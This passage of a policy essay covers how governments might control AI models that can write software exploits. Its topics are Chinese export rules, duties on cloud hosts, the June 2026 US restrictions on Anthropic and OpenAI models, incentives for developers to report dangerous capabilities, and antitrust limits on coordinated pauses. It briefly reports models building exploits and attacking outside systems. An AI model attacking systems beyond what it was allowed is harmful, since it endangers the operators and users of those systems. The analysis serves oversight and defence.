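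The ban on malicious-code technology could have more effect, because the automatic licences cover only restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. The draft leaves open two questions that determine how strong the ban is. One is whether a general-purpose model that can write exploits counts as malicious-code technology. The other is whether publishing a model is an export or puts it in the public domain, where the controls don't apply. If publishing makes a model exempt, a developer could avoid the ban by publishing its model, which would also spread the ability to write exploits.

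A temporary registration rule took effect on the day of the announcement, and exporters must judge for themselves whether it covers them. Bommasani and colleagues warn against leaving that judgment to companies. An earlier AI rule in New York did so, and many companies seem to have decided that it didn't cover them.

Developers can also easily avoid the threshold of 2 trillion parameters by keeping their models smaller. No model from Z.ai or DeepSeek had crossed it by 20 October. The rules might still cover their best models through the top-ten ranking, which is worded so loosely that it could include almost any well-known model.

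The draft doesn't count foreign customers' use of a restricted model through an API or an app as an export. This favours companies that keep their weights private and sell access, as Alibaba has begun to do with its flagship. If the rules delay the spread of offensive cyber capabilities at all, they may do so by making closed models more commercially attractive, rather than through the ban.

On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the measure as a proposal. Chinese companies may also face rules on how they build models, including models they don't export. In early November, China's top economic planning body said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers, as Ding and Anderson reported.

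### Duties on those who host or distribute models

A government that has no power over a developer may have power over the websites that store its models' weights for download or the cloud companies that run its models for customers. Z.ai, for example, offers its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

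Kimi K3.1 Pro is too big for a home computer, so most criminals who want it have to rent computers that can run it or buy access from someone who runs it. A cloud company could check who its customers are, look for signs of an attack and close accounts. These measures wouldn't change when the model became available, but fewer people could use it unobserved.

Duties on cloud hosts work worst for small models, which need less hardware, so their users depend less on big cloud companies. One such model, GLM-5.3-Flash, built a working attack on Chrome for about $20. A criminal can also rent from a host in a country that doesn't impose these duties.

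Duties on hosts can also hurt defenders. An identity check could have delayed Hugging Face when it turned to a Chinese open-weight model during the July attack. A sensible rule would let hosts verify customers in advance.

American restrictions on Chinese models have so far aimed to protect government data. The Commerce Department, the Navy and several states have barred DeepSeek from official devices, but these bans don't stop anyone from using it in a cyberattack on a hospital.

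### Preparing defenders

Preparing defenders is the only approach that doesn't depend on which developer publishes first. The June order directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate on finding flaws, checking reports and distributing patches. It should help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, among others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

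Coordination could save work, because models from several developers probably find many of the same flaws and a maintainer would much prefer one report to three. But Glasswing's main problem has been a shortage of people to check and repair the flaws that models find. The order also steers grants towards companies that build tools for detecting flaws, which will add to the backlog unless someone pays for repairs too.

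*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' policies mostly cover preventing harm, with little on how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. In a crisis, they would be having the crucial conversations for the first time, without knowing what the others intended to do.

The Hugging Face attack fits this description well, since apparently no developer had decided beforehand what should happen when a victim asked for help.

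Mengesha proposes that a public authority maintain a registry of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps. For example, one scenario could be an open-weight developer releasing a model that can break into ordinary company networks. If every cloud company was relying on another to detect the misuse, the authority would discover this gap before such a model was released.

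Companies can easily make promises in a registry and not keep them, so Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans, for example with government contracts, and taking a deposit from companies that fail to act on theirs. The proposal is tentative, and it would work poorly without Chinese developers, who have no obvious reason to file plans with an American or European authority. The registry could still help defenders prepare for what those developers might release.

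### The restrictions of June 2026

Ten days after signing an order about voluntary review, the American government issued a much stronger directive, which barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched both models only days earlier, in the second week of June. It took them offline for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

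On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, about 20 in all. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that hours later Anthropic got permission to restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

Fable 5 stayed offline, although it was more heavily safeguarded than the other model. Officials may have thought it easier to vet a small group than to trust safeguards that the public could probe. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in the industry believed there was "any factual basis" for the action that led to Fable's shutdown.

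The Commerce Department's order did not last long. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a Shenzhen trade bulletin, listed its withdrawal on 6 July and classed the order as an export control. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* also reports that the government later lifted the restrictions on both models.

The order of 2 June says that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing of new models, but that clause limits only the order itself. The Commerce Department used a different power to stop Anthropic, and OpenAI complied with a request. A company that planned its release around the published text would not have expected such interventions.

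Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could have the newest models, with no law or process. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with it. Anthropic was in such a conflict with the Pentagon, but the government also restricted OpenAI's model, which makes simple retaliation a weaker explanation.

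The restrictions applied to three closed models from two American companies. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 around the same time, and the Commerce Department's actions toward Anthropic did not affect that release. At most, the hold temporarily made it harder to learn from the American models' outputs.

### Would companies stop reporting dangers?

David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the scrutiny. According to Sacks, Amodei came to Washington in April, said he had created a cyber weapon and got everyone worried. Two months later, Anthropic's models were the first the government blocked. A rival could easily conclude that it is better to keep quiet about what its own models can do.

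A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose that reporting a dangerous skill leads to a delay that costs the developer $100 million. If the developer says nothing, officials find out with probability *p*, and it then suffers the same delay plus a fine *F*. Reporting is cheaper only if

100 < *p*(100 + *F*)

where *F* is in millions of dollars. If officials have an even chance of finding out, the fine must exceed $100 million. With a fine of $1 million, the most that California can impose for one violation, reporting pays only if the chance of discovery is above 99%. A company with no other reason to be honest would stay silent.

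One reply is that silence would not have helped OpenAI. The company said that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross its own risk threshold and was better at finding and repairing flaws than at attacking, but the administration still asked it to limit the release. The June restrictions also did not visibly stop companies from reporting. Over the summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked outside systems, and in September OpenAI rated Astra as Critical. These disclosures are only mildly reassuring, because the record would not show a danger that a company had hidden.

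Outside testing is a better answer because, if a government institute measures a model's hacking skill, the duty no longer depends on what the developer admits. Testing raises *p* in the calculation. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests several developers' models, though it generally needs their cooperation to test before release.

A government can also protect people who report. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies and professionals often fail to report bad events even when the law requires it, as research on vaccine reactions suggests. Reporting works better when everyone wants the problem solved or when people who report get some protection. American aviation has a confidential system for safety reports and encourages voluntary reporting by offering limited immunity from enforcement.

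Immunity from fines would not remove the delay, though, which in the example is the developer's only reason to stay silent. A regulator also can't promise to let a dangerous model go ahead because its developer was honest about it. But it can apply the same delay to every model at that level, so that the honest company doesn't lose customers to a rival with an equally dangerous model. In June the government came fairly close to doing this for Anthropic and OpenAI, two weeks apart, using unpublished criteria. A written rule with the same effect would be much easier to defend.

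### Why developers can't simply agree

Governments find it hard to write such a rule, but American competition law makes it risky for developers to agree on one themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and an agreement between rivals to produce less is a classic example. Courts usually treat such an agreement as illegal *per se*, which means they don't weigh its benefits against its harm, as they do for most other agreements.

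Felstead applied this law to a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers four versions:

- If each developer decides for itself to pause, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
- If developers sign a contract to pause together, a court could well treat it as an illegal limit on output.
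- If each developer separately promises the same outside auditor to pause when any developer's model fails, the effect may be much the same. An independent auditor with objective tests would at least give the companies an argument for having a court weigh the benefits.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate competition law.

An agreement on who gets hacking models could raise similar problems. If Anthropic agreed to serve power companies and OpenAI to serve banks, each might vet its customers better, but dividing up customers is another classic antitrust violation. The two companies can still give vetted users priority, as both do, as long as each decides alone.

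A sympathetic official could not remove the antitrust risk, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce the Sherman Act in civil cases, and state attorneys general and private companies that claim harm can also sue. Felstead therefore wants new legislation or formal guidance to protect cooperation on safety. The law may deter companies even from agreements that a court would allow, since few want to be the test case.

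Legal permission to pause together wouldn't be enough, because a developer can earn more by staying out. Suppose that six developers could each earn 10 from a hacking model, and that a holdout picks up a fifth of what each pausing rival would have earned. The holdout earns 12 if one rival pauses and 20 if all five do, so the gain from refusing grows as more companies join.

Mengesha makes the same general point about safety measures, which benefit everyone but burden only those who slow down. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. In experiments where people contribute money to avoid a shared disaster, cooperation collapses when nobody knows how much is needed, even among players who want to cooperate. AI developers don't know how capable a model has to be before it causes a disaster, and they disagree about how close they are to that point.

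An agreement among the leading American companies would also have done little to delay GLM-5.3. But some kinds of cooperation don't require every developer to take part. Two companies that share a warning about an attack both benefit, even if a third refuses to join.

### The case for treating developers alike

An agency with a small staff can enforce a single rule for all developers better than it can enforce several, and a start-up can understand a single rule without hiring a team of lawyers. Treating developers alike is also fair, since a flaw in a hospital's software is just as dangerous when a small company's model finds it. A uniform rule also gives officials less room to reward friends or punish critics.

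Different rules for different developers also encourage lobbying, because exemptions are worth money to the companies that get them. If the threshold is $500 million in revenue or 2 trillion parameters, each company near it has a reason to ask for a slightly higher one. A single rule doesn't end the lobbying. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that Trump faced pressure from the technology industry before he signed the June order, and that the review period fell from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30. But lobbying against a common rule is less rewarding, because a company that weakens the rule for itself also weakens it for its rivals.

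The best argument for a common rule is that lawmakers don't know which developer will matter next. The lead in hacking skill changed hands between April and July. A common rule covers new companies from their first day, including those that a rule written around this year's companies could easily miss.

These reasons support a common trigger for all developers, but not identical duties. A law could apply to any model that reaches a fixed score on a hard test of exploit development. Before release, an outside body would test the model and the developer would warn the maintainers of affected software. For a set period after that, nobody outside the developer could have the model without safeguards. A closed developer with good filters could sell access immediately, while an open-weight developer could sell monitored access through its own servers until the period ended and then publish the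 weights.

Requiring only open-weight developers to wait is justified because they can't correct a mistake after release. They would complain about the difference, but a wait would harm them less than a ban would.

On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. A three-month wait would have kept them private until 14 November. But if the rule had covered Z.ai and not Moonshot, the benefit of the delay would have ended nine days early, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November. Even a well-designed wait therefore has to apply to every developer that is close behind.

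American and European governments could put pressure on Z.ai and Moonshot through cloud companies and market access, but only the Chinese government can readily make them delay a release. But its draft export rules would automatically license most open-source releases.
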